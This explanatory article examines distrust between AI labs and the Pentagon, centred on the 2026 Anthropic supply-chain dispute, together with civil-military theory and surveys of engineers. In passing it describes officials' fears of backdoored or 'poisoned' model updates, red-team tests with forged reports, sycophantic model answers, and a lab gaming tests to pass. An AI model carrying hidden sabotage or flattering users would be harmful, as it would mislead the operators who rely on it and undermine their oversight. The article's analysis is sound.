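# How distrust between technologists and the military affects the safety of defense AI

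## What is civil-military distrust, and how can it affect an AI system's safety?

In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco went through the Pentagon's reasons for excluding the AI company Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain. Officials still relied on only one factor specific to Anthropic, the judge found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and that factor was "trust". (Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under another statute. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.)

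Civil-military distrust is distrust between a country's armed forces and the civilian society they serve. In military AI the civilians who matter most are technologists: the engineers, researchers and managers who build the systems. Facing them are soldiers, but also the civilian officials who buy for those soldiers at the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. (The government has called it the Department of War since September 2025.)

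To distrust someone, here, is to expect them to act incompetently, in bad faith or against one's interests, which is more than disliking their aims. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's managers that their worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons were "understandable" but rejected their terms, which was disagreement rather than distrust. Six days later Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, predicted bad faith when he called it a "hostile party" in a memo and wrote that its model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

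Technologists and the military need each other more than they used to. During the Cold War, the Pentagon paid for technologies such as the internet and GPS, which industry later adopted. CITP's *Bridging Tech-Military AI Divides in an Era of Tech Ethics* summarizes a 2019 talk at Princeton in which Captain Sharif Calfee of the US Navy argued that since the 1990s technology has flowed from industry to the military instead. Calfee, who had interviewed 160 people at 50 organizations, said the Pentagon's buying process suits projects that take 91 months, while companies take up new AI in six to nine months. He also saw a growing "civil-military divide", meaning the difference in values, experience and knowledge between people in uniform and everyone else. Scholars more often call this the civil-military gap. Most members of Congress once had military experience, but most no longer do.

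### How a model reaches a classified network

An AI lab is a company that trains large general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. A lab's model usually passes through other companies and a round of tests before it reaches soldiers. The lawsuits have made Anthropic's model Claude a well-documented case. Much of the detail comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who is an interested party, but the government did not rebut it in the San Francisco court.

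The lab trains the model on very large collections of data, then trains it further to follow human intentions more reliably, a step meant to achieve what the field calls alignment. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a separate line of models that Anthropic had built for national security customers. Anthropic says in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that these models went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its others, but their safeguards differ. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which ordinary Claude may refuse to work with. The commercial service has safeguards that watch for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

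The next group is companies that already operate on the government's networks. A cloud provider supplies the computers the model runs on. A prime contractor holds the main contract with the Pentagon and may build another firm's model into its own product. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company that mainly serves government and defense customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), Claude would run inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's servers, at Impact Level 6. Level 6 is the Pentagon's grade for networks that handle secret data, and SiliconANGLE (2024) counted Palantir and Amazon among the few companies accredited for it. Anthropic also needed its own approval, and a Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

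Test and evaluation is the planned measurement of whether a system works as required, before and after it enters service. For each new Claude model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations before anyone may use it in operations. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with human answers. They might measure, for example, how often it summarizes intelligence reports correctly. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing, but it responds to feedback and requests. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A red team might add a forged report to the ones the model is given and check whether it treats the forgery as genuine.

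The model reaches military users only at this stage. According to Anthropic, they have used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Once the model is deployed, the lab cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model also does not change by itself, so improving it means training a new one and repeating the tests. Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it "is able to influence the operation of its models" only before deployment.

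Government lawyers eventually described a similar threat. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but the government later dropped that argument and warned instead of a "poisoned" update, a new version with sabotage already inside it. Catching such an update would depend heavily on the tests at handover. The District Court noted that the Pentagon's file didn't explain why those tests would miss the problem. But the judge also accepted that many software vendors could try to slip in unwanted functions without detection, and a large language model is harder to inspect than most software. Testing therefore reduces the grounds for distrust but doesn't remove them. At a hearing in May 2026, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough to act, according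 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Congress writes the rules for this equipment. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary make a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and then exclude the supplier. The law defines the danger as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" and requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered. Individual members also press the Pentagon about how it uses the equipment day to day. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, raised concerns about misuse of the new tools and about how little the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about them.

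### Who may use it for what

A usage policy is the part of a lab's contract that lists what its model may not be used for. By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon users of Claude was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nothing in the software enforced those two bans, so Anthropic relied on a promise from the user that it had no way to check.

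The Pentagon prefers an "any lawful use" clause (officials also write "all lawful uses"), which lets it use a model for anything the law allows, with no added limits from the seller. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the clause go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The eight include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details.

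One kind of contract requires the military to trust a company's judgment about what its product should do, while the other requires the company to trust the military and the law with that decision.

### Three things people mean by "safety"

An engineer who calls a model unsafe often means that it is unreliable. Language models make mistakes that are hard to predict, and some are sycophantic, meaning that their answers shift toward what the user wants to hear. A sycophantic model could present an analyst's favorite theory as a finding because the analyst favors it.

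A commander may consider an AI tool unsafe if it could stop working halfway through an operation or if someone outside the chain of command controls it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, raised this concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), objecting to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

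A civil-liberties lawyer may be thinking of the danger in how a system is used. It could work perfectly and obey every order while searching through the private lives of millions of people.

People constantly mix up these meanings of "safety", sometimes within a sentence. Anthropic told the appeals court that Claude "was not safe for either use" it had banned. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill American troops or civilians. Its objection to mass surveillance was that current law does not account for what AI can do with huge amounts of data about Americans, a problem that a more accurate model would make worse. Hegseth used "safety" in the sense of command and availability when he wrote that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". Anthropic and Hegseth could each call the other's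 position unsafe without misusing the word.

A safeguard meant to prevent harmful use can also seem like a faulty tool to a user with a legitimate question. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness. In a war, parties who already think badly of each other might be more suspicious of the same refusal.

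### Two stereotypes

A stereotype is a fixed belief about a group that people apply to its members whether or not it fits them. Two stereotypes come up often in this field.

One stereotype is the reckless warfighter, who treats the law as an obstacle and will field anything that might give an advantage, tested or not. The other is the naive or disloyal engineer, who has never been near a war, mistakes personal politics for ethics, and would leave troops without the tools they need. President Trump drew on the second stereotype when he wrote that Anthropic's leaders "have no idea what the real World is all about", and so did Hegseth when he promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service". The first is easy to find among people outside high office. For example, a reader commenting on the summary of Calfee's talk complained of "self-aggrandizing militarism".

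The people involved don't fit either picture well. Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The supposedly squeamish company had approved its model for offensive cyber operations. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who thinks Anthropic "overreached", wrote in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that military culture strongly emphasizes keeping a human in the loop, and that a weapon without one has to go through additional reviews.

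Some suspicion is based on facts. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Hegseth's January strategy set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. An engineer who reads that has reason to worry about skipped tests, but assuming that every officer wants to skip them would be stereotyping.

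### From a belief to a safety practice

Distrust can affect the safety of a military AI system only indirectly, when people's beliefs about the other side lead them to act in ways that change a practice safety depends on, such as sharing information, testing, setting standards or writing rules of use.

Distrust probably affects safety most simply when one side withholds information the other needs. Neuberger points out that the labs lack classified threat intelligence and a working knowledge of military principles such as proportionality, while the government lacks the labs' knowledge of how models fail. A lab might see its model turn sycophantic under certain prompts but not tell officials because it expects them to use the admission against it. The Pentagon's testers then wouldn't know to check for the problem.

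Distrust can also lead people to avoid the other side altogether. Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after more than three thousand employees signed a protest letter. When a company leaves, the military loses access to its engineers' knowledge. When the military excludes a supplier, testers similarly lose the people who used to answer their questions about the model.

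Distrust can also lead to over-control, where one side demands more say than the work requires because it expects the worst of the other. Each side accuses the other of this. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for any exception to its two bans. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations. A blanket "any lawful use" clause might also be over-control, or it might just reflect a large buyer's preference for standard terms.

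That last doubt applies to the whole chain. Calfee's list of reasons why companies avoid defense work includes slow contracts, low profits and the fear of losing customers abroad, none of which requires distrust. Secrecy law would keep threat intelligence from most engineers even if the military trusted them completely. The chain also doesn't always end in harm. Eighteen months of vetting and tests that the seller may not supervise both reflect an unwillingness to take a supplier's word, and both probably make the system safer.

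Distrust can also be the result of a dispute rather than its cause, as may have happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's restrictions were in place for two years while the Pentagon praised its model and cleared the company for classified work. The District Court found no mention in the record of Anthropic being untrustworthy until the contract dispute had become public.

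## What do theories of civil-military relations predict?

Scholars studied distrust between soldiers and civilians long before the Pentagon bought AI models. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Peter Feaver described the field's central problem, which is that a country needs armed forces strong enough to protect it and obedient enough not to threaten it. Anyone who gives specialists a dangerous job has a milder version of this problem, because the specialists know things that the person giving the orders can't easily check.

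The main theories lead to different remedies. Some favor distance between the two groups, others favor closeness, and Feaver's favors inspection. The theories are about generals and presidents, so applying them to AI companies is extrapolation.

### Huntington: keep the two sides apart

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) shaped how generations of American officers think about their job. Huntington argued that political leaders should decide when and why to use force, while officers should plan and run the operations, keep out of politics and get a good deal of autonomy in return. He called this objective control. Under subjective control, civilians try to keep the armed forces loyal by making them share civilian politics and values, which he thought made them worse at fighting.

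In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), the political scientist Risa Brooks criticizes the assumptions behind objective control. Objective control requires a clear line between political and military questions, and it turns advice into a transaction in which civilians state their goals and officers reply with options. During President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pushed for more troops and a full counterinsurgency campaign, and military leaders seemed to underplay the political obstacles. Ten years later, McChrystal said that, as a "technician", he had needed the troops to meet his operational objectives. An expert who considers only the military side of a problem can give technically sound advice on a plan that will fail for political reasons.

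Huntington's own forecast also did badly. He believed that the United States could get through the Cold War only if American society became more conservative, closer to the outlook of its officers. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's ideas suit African democracies, recounts Feaver's later reply that American society had instead become more individualistic. By Huntington's logic, friction should also have eased once the Soviet threat disappeared. *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) cites a study by Michael Desch that found that conflicts between officers and civilian leaders became more frequent instead.

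Under objective control, an AI lab would build a model to the military's stated requirements, hand it over and leave its use to the government. Each side would police its own members through professional standards. Neither would monitor the other much, so the lab wouldn't learn how soldiers used the model, and officers would learn little about how the lab had trained it. Huntington's theory predicts that this separation would make the system safer despite the mutual ignorance, because it lets each profession do its job well. An "any lawful use" clause comes fairly close to this arrangement.

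The weak point is the distinction between making the tool and using it. During training, somebody has to decide which requests a model refuses and how it indicates uncertainty about a possible target. These engineering choices also affect how an army uses force.

### Janowitz: let the two sides mix

The sociologist Morris Janowitz argued that technology was blurring the line between the military and civilian society by making the armed forces resemble any other large bureaucracy (*Military Mission*, an extract from his work in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960). Complicated weapons required "civilian-oriented technicians" to maintain and operate them. Nuclear weapons exposed civilians to roughly the same danger as soldiers. Officers whose main task was to deter a war had to think about politics and economics as well as battle.

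Janowitz's *The Professional Soldier* (1960) concluded that officers would accept civilian authority because they shared the values of the society they served. The Australian Army Research Centre calls this "Convergence Theory" and contrasts its closer ties between the military and society with the distance in Huntington's theory. But Janowitz didn't expect officers and civilians to merge. He wrote that the military respected engineers highly but rejected them as a professional model, because somebody still had to face combat. He quoted the military historian S. L. A. Marshall's complaint about people who smugly described the Second World War as a "great engineering job", when it had not felt like one to the men doing the fighting.

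Janowitz thought the armed forces needed a balance of three kinds of officer: the heroic leader, the manager and the technologist. *The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking*, an essay on what Australian officers can learn from Janowitz's book, describes his technologist as a specialist who seeks mastery of a technical field to support the military better. These technologists were officers who took orders, but the people who understand large language models best mostly work for companies. Part of the balance Janowitz wanted inside the armed forces therefore now depends on people outside them.

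Convergence theory therefore favors having engineers spend time with military units and officers spend time in labs, where each group would monitor the other from within. Less would stay hidden, because people who work together notice things that no contract requires anyone to report. Feaver objects that Janowitz, like Huntington, ends up relying on officers' professionalism to make them obey from day to day. Engineers and officers who think alike may also miss the same faults.

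Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) describes a close but more combative relationship between political leaders and generals. Cohen studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, wartime leaders who questioned their generals constantly and in detail. He called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and often but the political leader has the last word. For AI, officials would press engineers on how a model fails, engineers would be free to object, and the government would decide. This would bring out a lot of hidden information, provided the officials knew enough to ask the right questions.

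Rebecca Schiff's concordance theory, developed in the 1990s, holds that military intervention in domestic politics is less likely when the military, political leaders and citizens agree on four things: who becomes an officer, how the country makes decisions about its armed forces, how it recruits soldiers, and the style and customs of military life. In her view, this agreement matters more than whether the military is separate from civilian society or mixed with it. By extension, a lab, the Pentagon and the public could cooperate, however separate they were, if they agreed on what the lab's model was for. But Schiff was explaining coups and similar interventions, which are very different from faulty software.

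These arguments all depend on how far apart the groups are. Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn tried to measure this for *Soldiers and Civilians* (2001) by surveying military officers, civilian leaders and the general public in 1998 and 1999 about social values, foreign policy, the use of force and the military itself. The survey also compared civilians who had served in the military with those who hadn't. It measured a gap in opinions and experience, which may or may not change how people behave at work, and it did not examine engineers as a separate group.

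### Feaver: assume the gap and inspect

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) borrows a model from economics. One party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may want something different, as when a homeowner hires an electrician (Harnly, *More Isn't Always Better*, 2024). In Feaver's agency theory, elected civilians are the principal and the armed forces are the agent.

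The agent "works" when it does what the principal wants, in the way the principal wants it. Otherwise it "shirks", even if it is busy. Military shirking includes foot-dragging and leaks to the press, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. Advice can also be shirking, as when a general who dislikes a mission exaggerates the number of troops it needs. *Agency Theory* compares relying on a general's advice to relying on a car mechanic to say which repairs the car needs. Honest advice isn't shirking, even when it changes the principal's mind.

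The model starts with the preference gap, the difference between what the principal and the agent want. The principal then decides how closely to monitor the agent. Light monitoring might mean screening agents before choosing them, or relying on what political scientists call "fire alarms", outsiders such as reporters and think tanks who will publicize problems. "Police patrols", the principal's own audits and inspections, are more intrusive, and taking back the delegated task is more intrusive still. Monitoring takes money and time, and a principal who controls every detail loses the benefit of hiring a specialist.

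The agent now estimates the chance that the principal will catch it shirking and then do something about it. Economists had usually assumed that punishment follows automatically. Feaver dropped that assumption, since a president may find a popular general hard to punish. Sulmasy and Yoo, who base their account on Feaver's book, state the resulting condition. The agent shirks when:

**gain from shirking > chance of discovery × chance of punishment × cost of the punishment**

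Suppose the Pentagon asks a lab to test a new model on military tasks, but the lab would rather reuse its commercial tests. Testing as asked is worth 6 points to the lab and reusing the commercial tests is worth 10, so the lab gains 4 points by shirking. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Gain from shirking | Chance of discovery | Chance of punishment | Cost of punishment | Expected cost | What the lab does |
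|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close monitoring | 4 | 50% | 50% | 20 | 5 | Works |
| Light monitoring | 4 | 20% | 50% | 20 | 2 | Shirks |
| Light monitoring, similar preferences | 1 | 20% | 50% | 20 | 2 | Works |
| Close monitoring, but the Pentagon can't easily replace the lab | 4 | 50% | 10% | 20 | 1 | Shirks |

With a gain of 4 and a 50% chance of punishment, the lab tests properly only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. The bottom row is perhaps the most relevant to AI, because a customer that depends on one supplier can inspect it thoroughly and still have little power over it.

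Sulmasy and Yoo think something similar happened in the 1990s. Civilians monitored the armed forces closely, even choosing bombing targets during the Kosovo campaign, but President Clinton was too weak politically to punish well-known officers. General Colin Powell had already argued against intervening in Bosnia in the *New York Times* as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The model fits this episode, but several other explanations also fit, including Clinton's own hesitation.

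More inspection doesn't always help. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, showed that an agent may shirk more when the principal has more information, if the agent's pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level. One likely reason is that an agent who knows exactly how it will be measured can do just enough to avoid the penalty, while an uncertain agent does extra to be safe. A lab that knew the pass mark for every military test might be tempted to do only enough to pass. Agents under closer inspection can also resist in other ways. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued that officers who see new technology eroding their autonomy will bargain tacitly over how many resources the president commits to a crisis. A closely inspected lab might likewise bargain harder over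 the terms of its contract.

On this theory, the Pentagon should monitor the lab's training and testing, because the lab can hide weaknesses there. Mixing the two sides makes the system safer if it brings their preferences closer or makes shirking easier to spot, but neither mixing nor separation makes it safer in itself.

The model also applies in reverse when a lab bans certain uses of its AI, because the lab wants its bans followed and the Pentagon can hide whether it follows them. A lab that can't see the prompts on a classified network has almost no chance of discovering a breach by itself. Officials will then follow the bans only if they already want to, or if a court, Congress or a reporter is likely to find out about a breach.

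A more basic limitation is that Feaver's model measures obedience rather than safety. Sulmasy and Yoo apply it to military lawyers who resisted the Bush administration's plans for trying terrorism suspects. (Yoo had worked on the administration's legal policy at the Justice Department, so he was not a neutral observer.) The Supreme Court later held that the military commissions violated the Geneva Conventions, so at least some of the supposed shirkers had a good point. Feaver's reply to such cases is that in a democracy civilians have "the right to be wrong". That may be the best answer to who should decide, but a disobedient agent might still sometimes produce a safer result.

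### An AI lab is not the "civil" side

Technologists and the Pentagon do not correspond to the civilians and the military in these theories. The defense secretary and the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic are both civilians who answer to an elected president. The right to be wrong belongs to citizens and the people they elect, and a lab's managers are not elected. A company that restricts what the Pentagon may do is therefore not exercising civilian control of the military in Huntington's or Feaver's sense, even if its restrictions are wise.

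A lab also isn't much like an army, partly because it can turn down work, while an officer can't turn down a lawful order. Feaver limited his theory to armed forces that see themselves as agents and accept the civilians' right to punish them, whereas Anthropic sued over its punishment. *Agency Theory* argues that this limit is too strict and that the model is useful wherever monitoring and punishment are possible. The argument is meant for fragile democracies, which might get the African Union to penalize a disobedient army that they can't discipline alone, but a lab would easily meet the looser condition too.

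Fahn and Hadjer (2014) provide a precedent for treating a company as a military agent. They applied the economics of hidden effort to private military companies, and their paper opens with a 2011 remark by the Pentagon official Ashton Carter: "We are simply not going to go to war without contractors." They drew on relational contracts, which are understandings that hold because both parties value their future business, not because a court would enforce every detail. Much of a lab's work fits this description. The Pentagon can screen a lab, test its product, reward it with more work or replace it, but it can't court-martial its employees.

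A lab is also a second source of expertise, alongside the officers who know about war. It then resembles Huntington's professional, or Cohen's general in an argument with Churchill. A lab that warns that its model is too unreliable to choose targets is giving advice that requires its technical knowledge. If it turns the warning into a contractual ban, it is also making the decision. An objection to mass surveillance depends less on technical knowledge. Engineers can explain what a model makes possible, but they have no more expertise than other citizens on whether a government should do it.

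As an interest group, a lab lobbies, sues, speaks to the press and protects its revenue and reputation. It can also appeal to more than one part of the government. Huntington, in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (reprinted in 2012), argued that the Constitution now obstructs civilian control, and political scientists have generally expected an agent to gain freedom when the president and Congress disagree. Harnly tested that idea on three Air Force disputes and found it unreliable. Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring its A-10 attack aircraft, which the Obama administration also wanted to retire. The Air Force also lost its fight to keep space operations when Congress agreed to create the Space Force. A lab with allies in Congress may similarly have to answer to Congress as well as the executive branch, without gaining any freedom.

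Harnly also found that agents don't always want more freedom. Drawing on Jeffrey Donnithorne's work, Harnly explains that an agent should want the chosen policy to be specific and binding if it prefers that policy, and vague if it doesn't. This helps explain why a company that fears misuse might ask for an exact list of banned uses, and why the officials it deals with might prefer a broad phrase about the law.

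Of the three descriptions, the one that treats the lab as an agent under contract probably explains the most about safety, because what the lab delivers and what it conceals both affect the system directly. That description needs to be amended to include that the lab can stop working with the Pentagon and that the Pentagon also keeps secrets.

### Which kind of trust is missing?

Agency theory leaves little room for trust, because a principal who can detect and punish shirking doesn't need to trust anyone. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) looks back on his 1996 article and concedes that he was right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. He now wants scholars to pay more attention to norms that build "the trust that lubricates day-to-day civil–military interactions".

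In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. In their model, trust depends on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular area. Benevolence means goodwill toward the truster, beyond any profit motive. Integrity means sticking to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

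Pentagon officials have rarely doubted that the big labs can build good models. When a president says that a company's leaders don't understand the real world, he is questioning their judgment about war and politics. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives a more careful reason to doubt that commercial skill carries over to war. Commercial AI has plentiful data, many chances to practice and the protection of the law, while war is rare, confusing and lawless. Models have improved greatly since Lindsay wrote, but wars still provide far less training data than office work does.

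Officials' more serious doubts are about a supplier's benevolence and integrity. Calling a supplier a "hostile party" denies its benevolence, and fearing a sabotaged update calls its integrity into question. Resentment also plays a part. According to CITP, Captain Calfee told his Princeton audience that some people in government resent being shunned by companies and academics because the military paid for the foundational work in computer science and AI.

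Technologists, in turn, may doubt officials' ability to recognize when a model is unreliable, and their integrity in keeping promises that outsiders can't check. Benevolence is harder to apply here, because engineers often worry about harm to other people, such as a villager under a drone. But the worry is personal for some engineers. A reader of the summary of Calfee's talk pointed out that tech companies employ people from all over the world, including some who have lived in war zones and may have been targets of the US military.

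Under Mayer and colleagues' idea of integrity, an officer who scrupulously obeys the law might still lack integrity in the eyes of an engineer who thinks the law allows too much. But if distrust means more than disliking someone's aims, that engineer may disagree with the officer without distrusting them.

The distinction matters because evidence that settles one doubt may leave another unresolved. When a model passes its tests, officials learn that the lab is capable, but they learn little about whether it would tamper with the next version. An engineer can likewise admire a general's competence and still wonder what the Pentagon will do with the model in secret. Both doubts concern conduct inside a lab's training runs or on a classified network, where inspection is hardest.

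## How far apart are technologists and the military?

In 2020 the Pentagon asked the White House budget office for permission to survey software engineers about military AI. Reporters and commentators had written a lot about a split between Silicon Valley and the armed forces, especially after Google's staff protested against Project Maven. But officials argued in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* that most of them had relied on preconceptions or on anecdotes about individual engineers. They expected to spend $650,000 on the survey.

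The actual gap between engineers and officers is the difference in what they think, and the perceived gap is how large each group believes that difference to be. An officer who has read only about engineers who sign protest letters may overestimate how many engineers share their views. The perceived gap probably matters more for distrust, because people act on what they believe about the other side, but researchers have mostly measured the actual gap.

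### What engineers thought of military work

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, surveyed people with AI skills at US companies. The title combines two respondents' answers, one giving the best reason to take Pentagon work and the other the best reason not to. The researchers worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and 160 replied. (A later summary by CSET dates the survey to 2019 and counts 164 responses, but only the focus groups took place in 2019.)

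About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% felt neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Few felt strongly either way, but more were extremely positive than extremely negative. West Coast and East Coast engineers did not differ significantly.

The type of project mattered much more. Each respondent read about one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those who read about using augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were small (about 18 of 21 people and 8 of 19 were willing), so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the overall difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically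 significant.

Few respondents were willing to confront their employer. Across all five contracts, 36% would have expressed interest in joining the project, 24% would have done nothing and 20% would have avoided it. Resigning, protesting in public and speaking out publicly were the least popular options.

Respondents asked about the downsides of Pentagon work most often chose discomfort with how the Pentagon might use what they built. Far fewer chose disagreement with its mission. The discomfort could reflect distrust or just disagreement, but some written answers did express distrust. One respondent's "bias" was to assume that the Pentagon would use the work for purposes the respondent opposed, unless someone showed otherwise. Another doubted officials' ability, worrying about those "who don't understand the potential and limits of AI".

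Respondents who had worked for an employer with Pentagon-funded research were more positive, especially if they had worked on the funded project themselves. Experience may have changed their minds, or people who already liked the military may have chosen those jobs. Aiken and colleagues also checked federal contracting data and found that whether a respondent's current employer had a recent Pentagon contract made no difference. They think this is because many employees at such companies don't work on the contract and may not know about it.

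In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, partly to reassure technologists like those surveyed. The survey began the following month, which may help explain why 67% of respondents were not at all familiar with the principles. Respondents were given a link to them and asked whether they changed their willingness to work with the Pentagon. Over half said no, and almost all the others said they were now more willing. Most respondents (59%) were also not at all familiar with any specific Pentagon AI projects.

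Academic researchers were more suspicious. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers from around the world with papers accepted at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The response rate was 17%. Respondents rated how far they would trust various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Those doing research in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, with slightly different wording, the average was 1.56.

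The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the American public did, rating it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. They also trusted their own country's government more than its military.

The public's view may have changed since 2018. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a poll on whom Americans trust most with decisions about AI. The military and AI companies each got 14%, behind an independent scientific or ethics board with 22%. Because respondents chose the one they trusted most instead of rating each institution, the poll can't show whether trust in the military has fallen.

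### RAND's scenarios

In 2021, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, carried out the survey that the Pentagon had wanted. The survey was part of Ryseff's study *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, which focused on software engineers at elite technology companies. RAND received 1,178 responses from engineers in Silicon Valley, engineers at traditional defense contractors and alumni of leading computer science departments, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). It published the results in 2022.

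RAND asked respondents to rate how comfortable they were with scenarios in which the US military used AI. The scenarios varied in how far the AI was from the battlefield, how destructive the action was and how closely a human supervised it. According to RAND's key findings, republished by an Argentine defense university as *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, engineers in Silicon Valley were comfortable with a variety of military uses, but about a third of those at the three technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal ones. CSET, which compared the two surveys, adds that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of uses that included auditing payments, helping after natural disasters and intercepting unmanned weapons by force.

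The three surveys asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in all three, acceptance falls as the AI's role gets closer to killing people.

| Use of AI | Response | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
| Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed to other researchers working on it | Zhang and colleagues |
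| Headsets for US soldiers in battle | 42% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
| Lethal uses in general | About a third uncomfortable (Silicon Valley companies) | RAND's key findings |
| Lethal force without human supervision | 71% uncomfortable | CSET on RAND's survey |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed to other researchers working on them | Zhang and colleagues |

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Few people in the CSET survey said they would do either, but none of its hypothetical contracts was for an autonomous weapon. Resigning is also much harder than saying in a questionnaire that you would.

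Nearly 90% of the engineers in RAND's survey thought that military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from foreign aggression, and more than 75% in each of the three groups saw China and Russia as serious threats. The engineers had little trust in leaders of any kind, and trusted the CEOs of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials or the heads of federal agencies. In the CSET survey, by contrast, more than 75% of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public's interest. People may well trust the company they work for more than they trust CEOs in general.

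RAND's focus group guide also includes questions on whether the Pentagon and technology CEOs tell the truth about what they do, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues called integrity. But RAND planned to use the focus groups only to help interpret the survey, so they would not show how common doubts about honesty are.

The biggest weakness of the RAND survey is that only 1.1% of the people it contacted responded. The other 99% might have been friendlier to the military, more hostile or just busy. The CSET researchers, whose response rate was 4%, tested an invitation that didn't mention defense or security and got about the same response, which is mildly reassuring. I'd trust the order of the rows in the table more than any single number, since 

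three quite different samples produced much the same pattern.

Other evidence from the period also suggests a modest gap. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2019 BuzzFeed News survey in which 59% of tech workers agreed that tech companies should work with the government on military projects. They also cite an analysis of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020 that found no systemic divide between Silicon Valley and Washington.

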